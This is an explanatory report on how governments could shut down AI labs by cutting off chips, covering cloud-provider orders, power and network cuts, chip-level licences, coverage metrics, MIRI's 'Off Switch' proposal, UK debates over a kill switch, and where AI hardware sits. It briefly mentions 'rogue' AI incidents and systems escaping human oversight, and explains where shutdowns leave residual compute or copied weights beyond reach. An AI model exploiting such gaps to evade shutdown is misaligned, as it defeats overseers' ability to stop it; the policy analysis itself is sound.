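# Shutting off an AI lab by blocking its chips: how far a government's control of hardware reaches

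## What it means to switch off a lab through its hardware

A hardware off-switch is a government's ability to stop an AI developer from training or running its models by denying it the use of the chips they need. The strongest AI systems run across many machines, so they can't be shut off at a single point, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026). Governments instead have various legal and physical ways to cut off a company's access to chips, some affecting chips it hopes to get next year and others affecting chips that are running now.

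After a series of incidents with "rogue" AI systems in the summer of 2026, US lawmakers proposed several laws requiring "AI kill switches". *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), a briefing from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, compares them to the emergency systems that halt a refinery or chemical plant when conditions turn hazardous. *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (Klaassen and Frazier, 2026) objects that nobody has made clear who would use such a switch, what it would shut off, and when using it would be justified. What it would shut off depends on how chips, companies and models are connected.

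### Chips, clusters and models

An accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor built for the arithmetic that AI models need. Most are graphics processing units (GPUs), nearly all designed by Nvidia. Google has its own type, the tensor processing unit (TPU). Because accelerators differ in computing power, analysts often count them in H100-equivalents. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, defines one H100-equivalent as the peak performance of one Nvidia H100.

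*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) uses "cluster" for any amount of computing hardware that works as a single system. Clusters are housed in data centres, and Epoch AI defines an AI data centre as one or more neighbouring buildings that hold specialised AI hardware and share a hardware owner or a facility operator. The largest in Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) is the one Amazon runs for the developer Anthropic at New Carlisle. It has about 1,037 megawatts for its computers, while the city of San Diego draws about 800 megawatts on average.

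Training is the computation that produces a model. The developer feeds a neural network huge amounts of data and adjusts the network's internal numbers, usually for weeks or months on very many linked accelerators. The final numbers, called the model weights, are stored in an ordinary file that anyone who holds it can copy. Inference means running the finished model to answer requests or carry out tasks. Sastry and colleagues estimate that running one copy takes perhaps a few dozen chips, while training a leading model takes tens of thousands. A government can therefore take away the cluster that produced a model and still leave enough chips elsewhere to run it.

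Big training runs also use less of a lab's computing than one might expect. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI divided its computing about evenly between inference and research and development in 2025. Within research and development, at least in 2024, most of the computing went to experiments rather than the final training runs for released models. So a government that wanted to stop a lab from making stronger models would probably have to block computing for its experiments too.

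### The companies between the chip and the model

An AI developer rarely owns all the land, buildings, power equipment and chips it relies on. The campus that OpenAI uses at Abilene, Texas, is a publicly documented example. Robb (2025) reported in *Stargate Attracts More Funding for Texas-Sized AI Factory* that Lancium found the land and provides the power infrastructure, while Crusoe puts up the buildings. Crusoe and the investment firm Blue Owl Capital raised $15 billion for the construction, and Oracle, a cloud provider, committed about $40 billion to Nvidia chips for the site, according to TechSpot. Oracle owns those chips and OpenAI uses them. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* estimates that they amounted to roughly a million H100-equivalents by November 2026.

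Renting on this scale is normal. Epoch AI found that OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent the rest from cloud providers such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave. Google DeepMind and Meta's AI lab, by contrast, belong to parent companies that own huge amounts of hardware. Labs sometimes rent from competitors. For example, Epoch AI lists Anthropic as the user of Colossus 1, a data centre owned by the developer SpaceXAI.

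The chain can also extend past the developer to business customers. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a Brown University white paper by Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026), describes a hypothetical mid-sized firm that licenses a leading model's weights for private use and trains the model a little further for commercial cyber operations. The firm runs the modified model on capacity it leases in a colocation data centre, where customers' machines are housed in a building run by another company. The developer's licence terms limit what the firm may build and sell, but they give the developer no operational control over the modified system or the machines it runs on, so an order to the developer would not stop the system.

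### What "off" can mean

Stopping a training run is the narrowest goal. It prevents a model from being completed, or at least delays it. Developers save copies of the weights during training, so a halted run can in principle resume later on other chips.

Stopping one model's inference is different because the model already exists. The more targeted option is a model-level shutdown, in which the developer stops the model and cuts off its users. Colgan and colleagues point out that this fails when copies are already running on machines the developer does not control. The alternative is a facility-level shutdown, which stops all or part of a data centre, regardless of whose models run there.

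A government might instead want to stop all of a developer's computing, including every training run, experiment and product, at every site and with every provider. For OpenAI at the end of 2025, that would have meant shutting off about 1.7 million H100-equivalents and a service with around a billion users.

The lab also has to stay shut down. A company that loses its chips still has its staff, its money and, unless someone has seized every copy, its model weights. It can look for other accelerators to rent or buy. A fast shutdown that lapses after a week might be enough to stop a system in the middle of a cyberattack, but it would be nearly useless against a company determined to finish a training run.

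### Ways of blocking

Denying a lab new chips is the method with the longest record. In October 2022 the United States used export controls, which act at the point of sale, to prohibit selling the most AI-relevant chips to Chinese organisations. It updated the rules a year later.

A government can also order the cloud provider to suspend service. The provider then closes the developer's account or stops its jobs, and the machines stay where they are. According to a 2023 article in the magazine Asterisk, the researcher Lennart Heim cites Silk Road, an illegal online market, as a precedent. US authorities identified the data centres that hosted the site and forced them to shut it down. Heim suggests that the same approach could halt a training run midway. However, Silk Road was a website, and a company with contracts for a million accelerators would have far greater legal resources.

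Cutting the network or the power is cruder, but it needs no cooperation from the developer. Heim, Anderljung and Belfield (2024) note in *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute* that inference clusters need constant internet traffic to serve customers, whereas training clusters typically read data stored on site. Cutting a building's outside connections would therefore end a public service at once, but a training run inside could in principle continue. Cutting the power stops both unless the building has another source. Colgan and colleagues place disconnection from the electrical grid last of six escalating responses because they consider it the least precise and the most costly.

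The remaining method is to disable the chips themselves, for example with an operating licence that expires unless someone renews it. This would work wherever the chips were, but it is the least developed method. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviewed 20 hardware mechanisms and put enforcement built into the chip among the least mature.

### How to judge a measure

Whether any of these methods "works" depends on what one asks of it. Four tests separate the questions:

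- Coverage is the share of a developer's usable accelerators that an order can reach. Whatever it misses is residual compute. An order that reached 90% of OpenAI's hardware at the end of 2025 would have left about 174,000 H100-equivalents, more than the leading data centres held in mid-2024 (around 100,000).
- Speed is the time between the decision to act and the moment when the chips stop.
- Duration is how long the developer then stays without them, counting its efforts to find replacements.
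- Precision concerns everyone else: how much unrelated computing stops too? Feldgoise and colleagues contrast cutting power to a single chip with cutting power to an entire data centre.

Shutting down a data centre can affect one company at some sites and several at others. Epoch AI lists OpenAI as the only user of the Abilene campus, but lists SpaceXAI, the coding tool Cursor and Anthropic as users of Colossus 2. Shutting Colossus 2 to stop one of them would affect all three. Abilene is also getting more crowded. Fortune (2026) reported that Crusoe would build two more data centre buildings for Microsoft right beside OpenAI's.

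A measure can do well on duration and fail completely on coverage. Suppose the United States bans chip exports to a foreign developer whose computing is growing as fast as OpenAI's did in 2025, when it went from about 386,000 to 1.74 million H100-equivalents. If the ban holds and the developer finds no other supplier, after a year it will have about 22% of the hardware it would otherwise have had, and the gap will keep widening. That is a strong result on duration. But every accelerator installed before the ban will still be running, so the ban will have halted no training run and no model, and its coverage as an emergency stop is zero. The result on duration is also conditional because, as Ansari points out, export controls alone do not provide a way to check who uses a chip after its sale, or to keep a banned company from renting equivalent computing through the cloud.

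### Why policy researchers fixed on hardware

The idea that governments might control AI through its chips predates talk of kill switches. According to Asterisk, researchers at OpenAI observed in 2020 that chips are made of physical materials that are "countable, trackable, and inspectable". Sastry and colleagues, 19 authors from universities, research institutes and OpenAI, built this into a general case for "compute governance", the use of computing power to influence AI. They argued that computing hardware has four properties that data, algorithms and trained models mostly lack.

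The hardware used to train a leading model is detectable because it consists of thousands of chips in a large building with conspicuous power and cooling equipment. Officials carrying out a shutdown would therefore know where to go. This argument still holds for the largest sites. Sastry and colleagues wrote of clusters that used dozens of megawatts. The biggest sites now use around a thousand, and a private group such as Epoch AI can follow them with satellite images and building permits. The argument is weaker for inference because, as Colgan and colleagues stress, the sites that could run a model are smaller, more numerous and less visible than those that could have trained it. Satellite images also don't show whose models are inside a data centre.

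Computing hardware is excludable, meaning that one party can keep another from using it. Whoever holds a chip can disconnect it from the network or the power supply, which is what makes a shutdown possible. Information is much harder to withhold. Sastry and colleagues recall that the US government tried and failed in the 1970s to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm. Model weights are also information, so disconnecting the chips stops the machines but leaves the model intact.

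Chips have known specifications, and anyone with access can count them, so a government with access could calculate what share of a developer's computing power it controls and check how much the developer has left. Without access, the count is rough. Epoch AI's 90% range for OpenAI at the end of 2025 runs from 1.25 million to 2.19 million H100-equivalents. If a government had only that estimate and stopped 1.25 million, it could not tell whether it had reached the whole fleet or 57% of it.

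Finally, AI chips come from a concentrated supply chain. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes the large majority of the most advanced ones, using lithography machines that only the Dutch firm ASML builds. According to the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, some steps in the chip supply chain have one to three manufacturers, while each of the sensitive goods that nuclear exporters control has between 6 and 59. This concentration would mainly help a government keep a lab shut off, since a developer that has lost its chips has few places to get more, but it does little to make the shutoff faster.

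Sastry and colleagues were mainly interested in making AI development visible to governments, steering resources and enforcing rules, rather than in designing an emergency stop. They disagreed among themselves about which of the policies they described were desirable. They mention that regulators could work with cloud providers to shut down an offending system immediately. But on their account, whoever possesses the chip holds the power to exclude, and that is seldom a government. At Abilene possession is divided, because Oracle owns the chips but does not operate the building. To turn those chips off, a US official would have to get Oracle or the building's operator to act, or cut the power and network lines from outside.

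## Four answers: it works, it works only for now, it fails in one country, it should not exist

Four camps disagree about whether governments should prepare to do any of this. Legislators in Britain and the United States want governments to soon have the legal power to order shutdowns. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit in Berkeley, California, thinks governments could stop AI development today by controlling the chips it uses, but might lose that ability without noticing. The UK government rejected a national kill switch in September 2026 because it expected one to achieve little. Other critics worry more about who would control a switch than about whether it would work.

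People disagree partly because they have different kinds of shutdown in mind. The legislators are mostly thinking of an emergency that is already under way, so speed matters most to them. MIRI wants the world to be able to stop a whole industry, possibly for decades.

### It works, and governments should build it

In Britain the proposal comes from Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, whose amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would let ministers order the emergency shutdown of a data centre or an AI system running in one. UK Parliament's *“Last-resort” powers in respect of data centres and AI models* (2026) lists eleven other MPs as sponsors: seven from Labour, two Conservatives, one from Plaid Cymru and one independent. ControlAI, a campaign group that opposes the development of superintelligence (AI far beyond human abilities), is on the same side, as are US Representatives Ted Lieu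 and Nathaniel Moran. By September 2026 members of the House of Lords were also asking for emergency powers, as Kelly (2026) reported in *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*.

Supporters begin with the size of the possible harm. The MPs have in mind a catastrophe that costs lives, cripples essential services or undermines national security, according to Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems*. Sobel's amendment mentions hostile states and other attackers who use AI, systems that can carry out cyberattacks on their own, and systems that escape human oversight. Only the last of these requires a belief that AI could escape human control, so someone who expects nothing worse than a capable criminal gang could still want the government to have this power.

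AI systems run on hardware housed in buildings, and anyone who operates a building in Britain has to obey British law. The bill that Sobel wants to amend already brings data centres under the country's cyber security rules, so the amendment would add one more duty to a legal relationship that ministers and operators will have anyway.

Supporters also think data centres need to prepare before an emergency. An official who contacts a data centre during an attack needs a secure line, and the person who answers needs to know which machines to stop and how. Sobel would require operators to install the necessary equipment and hold regular exercises. Without such a law, a company has little reason to practise switching off its own customers.

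Finally, supporters see the power as insurance. Sobel calls it a "last resort", and a power that ministers never use costs little beyond the equipment and the drills. For some supporters it is also a fallback. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reports that more than 70 MPs and peers asked the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, to back Sobel's separate bill to ban superintelligence. The government answered that a ban was not the right approach. ControlAI's founder, Andrea Miotti, and his co-authors proposed several layers of protection in a 2024 plan. According to *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025), the plan includes licences for large training runs and a treaty to prevent superintelligence for two decades. Someone who fears that licences and treaties will fail has good reason to want a shutdown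 power as well.

Kelly's headline objection is that a switch solves only half the problem, because British firms would still rely on foreign technology. Supporters can accept this as a reason to do something else as well. A more serious objection is that a minister can shut down the right data centre only after learning that an AI system is involved and where it runs, which may take longer than the attack.

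A cyberattack on the UK's Department for Work and Pensions in late 2026 shows how hard it can be to know which hardware to shut off. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) reports that on 30 November Burnham said the attack's speed and nature suggested AI tools had enabled it, but that investigations were continuing. The government was still working out whether AI had played a part, so it could hardly have named the building to switch off.

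Supporters can reply that Sobel's amendment asks for reasonable grounds, not proof, and that the AI system need only have contributed to the damage. They can also point to an amendment that the government tabled on 19 October, which should help officials find out how AI cyber incidents happen, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. These replies address the legal standard, but a minister would still need to know where the AI system is running. A British operator whose own system goes wrong will usually know this, but if an attacker rented the chips under a false name, officials might need days to find them, or might never find them. The case for the switch is therefore much better for accidents at known sites than for attacks by unknown people.

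### It works, but only while the chips are concentrated

MIRI's version is more ambitious. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) use "Off Switch" to mean the technical, legal and institutional infrastructure that would let the world halt dangerous AI development on demand. The Halt itself would be a global moratorium on frontier AI, lasting until the field had justified confidence that it could continue safely. MIRI wants both because it believes the present course is highly likely to end in catastrophe, including human extinction. Barnett and Scher argue that even people who reject this forecast should want the Off Switch, because humanity should be able to stop AI development if it ever decides to.

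In practice, the Off Switch would work like an inspection system. States would ban training runs above a set amount of computing and move all clusters over a certain size into data centres that inspectors can monitor. They would also track new chips from the factory, restrict research that makes small clusters more capable, and let rival states check all of this. Existing models could keep running unless they were catastrophically dangerous. As a last resort, if states did not trust the monitoring, they could switch the chips off and let a rival's inspectors confirm it, but they would lose all the useful work those chips were doing.

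Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, explains why this might be possible now and impossible later. The argument has five steps:

1. Training a leading model needs a large cluster, and most of the world's AI computing power sits in relatively few large data centres. Governments could therefore find and monitor it.
2. Running the finished model needs far fewer chips, and nobody knows how to prove that every copy of its weights is gone. So governments have to prevent the training of a dangerous model, because containing one afterwards may be too hard.
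3. Chips are spreading to more places, while better methods reduce the number of chips that a given level of ability requires.
4. Most such changes are hard to undo. Of the 15 developments that Barnett thinks could cost governments their control, five are almost impossible to reverse and six are difficult.
5. Nobody can tell in advance when these changes will have gone too far. Governments should therefore act early.

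The fifth step is the most original and the most debatable. Barnett argues that we can't tell where the "points of no return" are. Nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many, how to predict what a model will be able to do before it is trained, or how to measure whether a system could set off dangerous AI development by itself.

Regulators might have little warning before a dangerous model can be trained on a cluster too small for them to monitor. Barnett cites estimates that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. Suppose a dangerous model would take 100,000 GPUs to train today, and a regulator monitors every cluster with more than 1,000. With the same chips and training time, a developer could train an equally capable model on an unmonitored cluster after about four years at the slow rate, or less than 14 months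 at the fast rate. If a government planned for the slow rate and the fast one occurred, it would be about three years late.

The tools are not all ready either. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis graded 35 measures that might help to halt or restrict AI. By a count of their grades, 15 face no technological hurdle, 12 need significant work, and eight lack even a working prototype. The 15 include tracking chip shipments through manufacturers and controls at the data centre, such as switches that cut off its chips. The eight include chips that can report their own location. The tools for turning off a known American data centre are therefore closer to ready than those for finding chips that have disappeared into the grey market. In 2025 Barnett and colleagues expected the world's stock of AI computing to grow tenfold in two years and a hundredfold by 2030, so each year of delay leaves much more hardware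 to find.

A sceptic can object that MIRI's warning has no date. MIRI could have issued it in 2020 and could issue it again in 2030, and a government could not tell from any observation that it was acting too soon. Without a date, it is also possible that the window has already closed. Barnett counts a model as catastrophically dangerous if it can substantially help to develop a directly harmful successor. In November 2026 Burnham, after talking to the UK's AI Security Institute and the heads of AI labs, said that AI development might be approaching a stage that needed little or no human involvement. If so, the first models that meet Barnett's definition could be very close, and little time would be left for the cheap part of the plan.

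MIRI replies that the early measures impose little burden and are worth having anyway. Barnett asks governments to track AI hardware, keep the chip supply chain concentrated, develop ways of monitoring chips, require developers to report what their models can do, and start talking to rival states. These steps don't halt AI development, and governments that only wanted to slow or steer it would need much the same infrastructure.

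The reply is convincing for a register of large chip purchases, which would be useful even if MIRI is wrong about the timing. It is less convincing for some of the other recommendations. Barnett suggests limiting small buyers' direct purchases of chips, so that they rent computing through the cloud instead, and requiring new chips to prove their location to function. Those rules would affect universities and small firms that have done nothing dangerous, so it matters how early they are imposed, and MIRI's only argument about timing is caution.

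### One country's switch achieves little

The UK government responded to Sobel's proposal on 11 September 2026, when a spokesperson for the Cabinet Office, which leads on AI safety, told the BBC that the UK "cannot simply turn AI off". The spokesperson argued that blocking access to models in Britain would not stop people elsewhere from developing or misusing them. The BBC's report, quoted in Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026), added that the amendment could still go through Parliament but was now unlikely to become law. Lloyd (2026), in *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’ to stop attack by rogue AI*, also read the statement as opposition to a new "last-resort power".

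Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who takes the danger of AI seriously, told the BBC that switching off access to a model in an emergency would do little to protect people in Britain, who would still be "steamrolled by the super intelligences created in the US". He also doubts that one country could make a switch work unless AI providers and the whole infrastructure cooperated, according to *Britanski parlament zavrnil stikalo za izklop umetne inteligence* (2026), a report in the Slovenian technology magazine Monitor.

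Britain has no developer of general-purpose AI models of its own and depends on American and Chinese ones, as Smith (2026) notes in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*. A British order binds people and machines in Britain, but a dangerous model running abroad can still hurt people there. The order would therefore probably not reach the model causing the harm.

Whether this defeats Sobel's amendment depends on the emergency one imagines:

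- An AI system in a British data centre goes wrong and disrupts the hospitals connected to it. A shutdown order reaches the chips and ends the disruption. It makes no difference that the same model is still running normally in Virginia.
- A British electricity company relies on a model that runs abroad, and somebody has tampered with it. The government cannot stop the model, but it could make the company disconnect from it. That protects the grid from the model, although the company loses whatever the model was doing for it.
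- Attackers abroad use a model abroad to break into British systems. Turning off British data centres would not affect them, and it might deprive the defenders of their own AI tools.
- An American developer builds a system that nobody can control. A British order is irrelevant.

The Cabinet Office's argument is right about the last two cases. It fails in the first, and in the second it shows only that the protection is partial. Kokotajlo is plainly thinking of the fourth. Sobel's stated purpose was to let the government intervene in an emergency caused by AI "used or deployed by a data centre", which fits the first case best. The government also spoke of blocking access to models, whereas Sobel's main instrument is shutting down data centres and the systems in them. The September statement is therefore a weak argument against protecting domestic services, but a very strong one against relying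 on a British switch to stop a foreign developer.

The government's own behaviour makes its position harder to defend. *UK government seeks powers to secretly block risky tech suppliers* (Martin, 2026) reports that in August 2026 ministers asked Parliament for power to order companies in critical sectors, including data centres, to disable or remove a risky supplier's equipment. Such an order would not stop the supplier from selling the same equipment in other countries. Ministers evidently think protecting Britain is worthwhile even so, and the same reasoning seems to apply to AI.

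Removing a compromised device removes the danger, but when the danger is a model, an attacker can keep going by running another copy somewhere else. This is a reason to expect less from an AI switch than from a ban on a supplier. The switch could still help, because some AI emergencies will resemble the case of the compromised device.

The argument is different for the United States, because most AI chips are in American data centres and Kokotajlo expects the danger to come from there. If a British switch is useless because the models are American, an American one might be very useful. But Barnett warns that a state that slows its AI development alone risks falling behind its rivals, so lasting restraint needs other states to do the same and to be able to verify it. MIRI therefore accepts the Cabinet Office's premise but draws the opposite conclusion, that the switch should be built internationally.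 Barnett and colleagues mention one last resort that a single country might try. Since a few dozen advanced factories produce AI chips, it could impose a moratorium on making new ones, though this would leave every existing chip running.

By the end of November the UK government had moved some way towards the international answer. Burnham proposed four "guardrails" for a "Manchester Compact" on AI, to be agreed under Britain's presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027. The first is that AI does what people want, and that they can tell when it is going wrong "and step in". None of the four was a domestic shutdown power. This fits the September statement, since a government that expects little from such a power should look for partners. But "step in" does not specify who would turn off which machines, and intrusive checks will be hard to negotiate. Barnett concedes that world leaders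 are unlikely to accept them today, but notes that the United States and the Soviet Union allowed invasive monitoring of nuclear sites despite deep distrust.

### It should not exist

Some objections would apply even to a switch that worked perfectly. The critics object for different reasons, and few call for a complete ban. Smith, who is among the most critical of the British government's plans, accepts that AI risks are real and that the state has a role in reducing them. Taken together, though, the objections amount to a case against building the switch.

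The first fear is that governments will abuse the power. A government that can take away a developer's chips can put it out of business, and the threat alone can have an effect. If a minister who can declare an emergency and stop a company's computing dislikes how its chatbot answers questions about an election, the company has a reason to change the answers. A hardware shutdown is especially suited to this kind of pressure because it stops everything the company runs on those machines, including products that nobody considers dangerous. *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* raised a related worry about the American proposals, since a power is easy to use beyond its intended purpose when it is unclear who holds it and what triggers it.

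Smith argued in October 2026 that ministers were seeking very broad discretion over AI companies with little democratic scrutiny. Smith was criticising a neighbouring government clause, which would let officials inspect AI companies and require tests of their models, but the complaint about discretion also applies to Sobel's amendment. Under the August plan for risky suppliers, ministers could act without naming the supplier in public or sending it a copy of the order, and could forbid the company that received the order to talk about it. If a future AI shutdown power came with similar secrecy, outsiders would find it hard to tell whether ministers were responding to an emergency or pursuing a vendetta.

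MIRI researchers Barnett and Scher see the problem too. They rate the Off Switch path as low-risk for loss of control, misuse and war, but medium-risk for "lock-in", their term for outcomes such as a stable, global authoritarian regime. These ratings are their own judgements, not measurements, but the lock-in rating is telling because both researchers support the switch.

A second fear is that someone other than the government will trigger the shutdown. In a Commons debate on 16 June 2026, recorded in Hansard's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026), one MP warned that many imported devices contain kill switches that could devastate industries such as energy. Another recalled that Norway and Denmark had found them in hundreds of buses imported from China. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the science and technology committee, agreed that hostile use would be devastating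 in several sectors. They were discussing communications modules in vehicles and equipment, not AI, but a shutdown mechanism works for anyone who can give it a valid command. The risk depends on the design. If a minister phones an operator whose staff then stop the machines by hand, an attacker has to fool the staff. If the chips obey a remote signal, an attacker who steals the signing key could turn off a country's AI hardware at once.

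A shutdown would also affect the people who depend on the machines. Victoria Collins, a Liberal Democrat MP, told the same debate that about 55% of central government organisations have more than 60% of their computing estate in the cloud, mostly with two American companies. Onwurah said that Amazon and Microsoft hold 70% to 80% of the UK public cloud market, and that the government does not track how far it depends on them. A minister who shut down a large data centre might therefore learn which public services it supported only when they stopped. These figures cover ordinary computing as well as AI, so an order limited to accelerators would do less damage, though that advantage will probably shrink as more services use AI.

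A shutdown that stopped an attacker's model could also stop the model that defenders were using to find security flaws. Smith notes that researchers used OpenAI's tools to find a flaw in PHP, a programming language behind an estimated 70% of websites. Smith adds that, over time, developers might keep more models away from a country that could suddenly switch them off. Research by the Centre for the Governance of AI found that developers delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK compared with the US, and 11% in the EU. But the research concerned regulation in general, so the effect of a shutdown power is a guess.

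The best response to these objections is that governments already have such power and use it with fewer safeguards. Onwurah reminded the Commons that the US government had recently withdrawn foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's Fable 5 model, which required no kill-switch law. A government with no written power will improvise in a real emergency, so the practical choice may be between a power with rules and one without. Sobel's version would at least require ministers to explain themselves to Parliament and allow operators to go to court. MIRI adds that delay could eventually lead to more government intrusion. Barnett and colleagues admit that their measures would greatly expand government authority over AI, but they expect that controlling dangerous systems after release would take much more invasive measures, if it were possible at all.

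Critics can reply that writing the power into law also makes it easier to use. The equipment is in place and the staff have practised, so a minister faces fewer obstacles. A court can restore a company's access to its machines, but the company may struggle to win back customers who left in the meantime. The US action against foreign users also supports the critics, because it shows how readily a government will use its control over AI.

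Much of this depends on how likely the emergency is. Someone who thinks an AI catastrophe very unlikely would see almost no benefit in the switch to offset the full risk of misuse, while someone who shares MIRI's estimate would accept a fair amount of misuse in exchange for a switch that works. Evidence about where chips are and how quickly they can be shut down cannot settle that dispute, but it can show how much protection a government would get.

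### The factual questions that divide them

Six questions of fact separate the four camps:

- Where are the accelerators, and which states can reach them? The Cabinet Office's argument is strong for Britain only if the relevant chips are elsewhere. MIRI needs most of them to be in a small number of large, visible sites.
- Would cloud providers, chip owners and building operators carry out an order? Kokotajlo doubts that a national switch can work without them, while Sobel is counting on the law to make them cooperate.
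- How long does a shutdown take, including the time needed to find the right machines? Hours might be fine for halting a training run and far too slow for stopping a cyberattack.
- Who may give the order under existing law, and how quickly could a court reverse it? If governments already have wide emergency powers, a new statute may add more safeguards than power, and the abuse objection loses some of its force.
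- Can anyone disable chips from a distance? That would extend a government's reach beyond its own territory, which would weaken the case against a national switch. It would also give attackers something much more valuable to steal.
- What could a developer still do with the chips and model weights it had left? If a few dozen accelerators are enough to continue the dangerous work, even an order that reached 99% of a lab's hardware could fail.

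## Where the chips are and which states can reach them

About 72% of the AI computing power acquired worldwide since 2022 is in the United States and about 10% is in China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. The remaining 18% is spread across all other countries. A shutdown order works best inside the country that issues it, so most governments could switch off roughly their own country's share at most. The limit for the US government is higher than 72%, because American companies also own chips in other countries.

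### Counting chips by country

Epoch AI based these shares on customs records, plus an estimate of the chips China makes for itself. Trade data give a fairly good idea of where advanced AI chips go because almost all of them are packaged in Taiwan. The American lead is growing, and the US took 78% of new AI computing power in the first half of 2026, according to *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news article on the same data. China has about 18% of the world's AI chips but a much smaller share of the computing power, because it relies more on weaker chips. Customs records don't show who uses a chip after it arrives, and smuggling makes the Chinese figure less certain.

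Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, used a different method and got a similar answer for the US. They searched company announcements, existing lists and other public sources for AI supercomputers, meaning systems with at least 1% of the performance of the leading one when they opened. As of March 2025, the US had about 75% of the total performance in their data and China 15%. They estimate that their data cover only 10–20% of the world's capacity, but about half of the systems used for the 25 largest known training runs. The data include few of Google's TPUs, because Google rarely publicises where it puts them. Since two different methods both give the US around three-quarters, that figure is probably about right. China's share could plausibly be from 10% to 15%.

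*Compute North vs. Compute South*, an older census from the Oxford Internet Institute, counts cloud regions instead of chips. A cloud region is a group of linked data centres near a particular city. In October 2023, Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins used the websites of three American and three Chinese cloud providers to list each provider's regions and the GPUs customers could rent there. Only 39 countries had a cloud region, and 30 had one with GPUs. The H100, then the most powerful chip for training, was available only in the US and the Netherlands.

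The census is a poor guide to how much computing a state could stop. China had 27 regions with GPUs and the US had 22, although the US had far more computing power. Lehdonvirta and colleagues could not find out how many GPUs each region had, and they left out TPUs and private clusters. Some of their data are also dated. They found no rentable GPUs in the United Arab Emirates (UAE), which OpenAI has since chosen for one of its largest planned sites. But the census does establish that most countries contained no cloud region run by a big provider, so their governments had no public-cloud accelerators to shut down.

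### How concentrated the sites are

A government also needs to know how many buildings it would have to deal with. At the end of November 2026 Epoch AI had data on 99 AI data centres, with a combined 15.7 gigawatts of power for their computers. The five with the most computing power are all in the US:

- Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee: 1,475,000 H100-equivalents
- OpenAI's campus at Abilene: 1,019,000
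- Anthropic and Amazon's campus at New Carlisle: 818,000
- Meta's Prometheus: 770,000
- Microsoft's Fairwater Atlanta: 769,000

Colossus 2 has also overtaken New Carlisle in power capacity, with 1,246 megawatts.

Most of these numbers are outside estimates. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains that researchers find a site through news reports, permits or satellite images and then examine its cooling equipment. They use the number and size of the fans to estimate how much heat the building can shed, and from that its electrical power. They then estimate how many chips are inside from the power and what is known of the owner's chip purchases. Epoch AI thinks its power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time.

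In November 2026 Epoch AI applied this method to one of China's largest AI data centres, Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) excluded one of the site's three zones because its roofs had too few cooling towers for AI servers. They judged that three buildings in the other zones were running, partly because satellite images showed coloured "ghosts" around spinning fans. They estimated that those buildings held about 105,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B, equivalent to 81,000 H100s.

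Cottier and Bye estimate that the Huawei Horinger data centre has 7% of Colossus 2's capacity. Epoch AI's later figure for Colossus 2 lowers that share to about 5.5%. The 90% range for Horinger's capacity is wide, at 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents, but even the top is less than a tenth of Colossus 2's capacity. Cottier and Bye searched China's main data centre hubs and found only two other sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects that the site will reach only 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028.

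Barnett's case for acting early relies on most of the world's AI computing power being in "relatively few large data centers". The evidence supports a weaker version of this. Epoch AI estimates that its database of about a hundred sites covers 46% of the world's AI computing power, with a 90% range of 30% to 79%. Some of the rest may be in large sites that Epoch AI hasn't found, especially outside the US, where it has looked less. Some is in data centres below 100 megawatts, which attract less attention. A complete list would probably run to several hundred sites. Inspectors could manage that many, but shutting them all down quickly would be hard.

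### Where particular labs keep their chips

A country's share of the world's AI computing capacity is a poor measure of how much of any one lab's capacity it hosts. Stanford HAI (2026), Stanford University's AI institute, put the world total at 17.1 million H100-equivalents. OpenAI's capacity at the end of 2025, 1.74 million, would be about a tenth of that. If OpenAI rented all the capacity in a country with 1% of the world total, that country would host about 10% of OpenAI's capacity.

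Labs reveal little about where they train models and where they serve customers. According to Hugging Face's *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed*, there is no findable information about the hardware used to train at least 40% of top models, including its location. Epoch AI can often name a site's users, but contracts between labs and cloud providers are frequently secret, and it may not know how much of a site each user has.

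OpenAI's known sites are nearly all American. Besides Abilene, Epoch AI's mid-2026 list had a smaller Microsoft site that only OpenAI used, and three sites in Georgia, Wisconsin and Arizona that the two companies shared. Six more American campuses had not yet opened. The exception is Stargate UAE, where the Emirati company G42 owns the chips. Epoch AI projected that Stargate UAE would have the equivalent of about 250,000 H100s by December 2026 and 2 million by January 2028.

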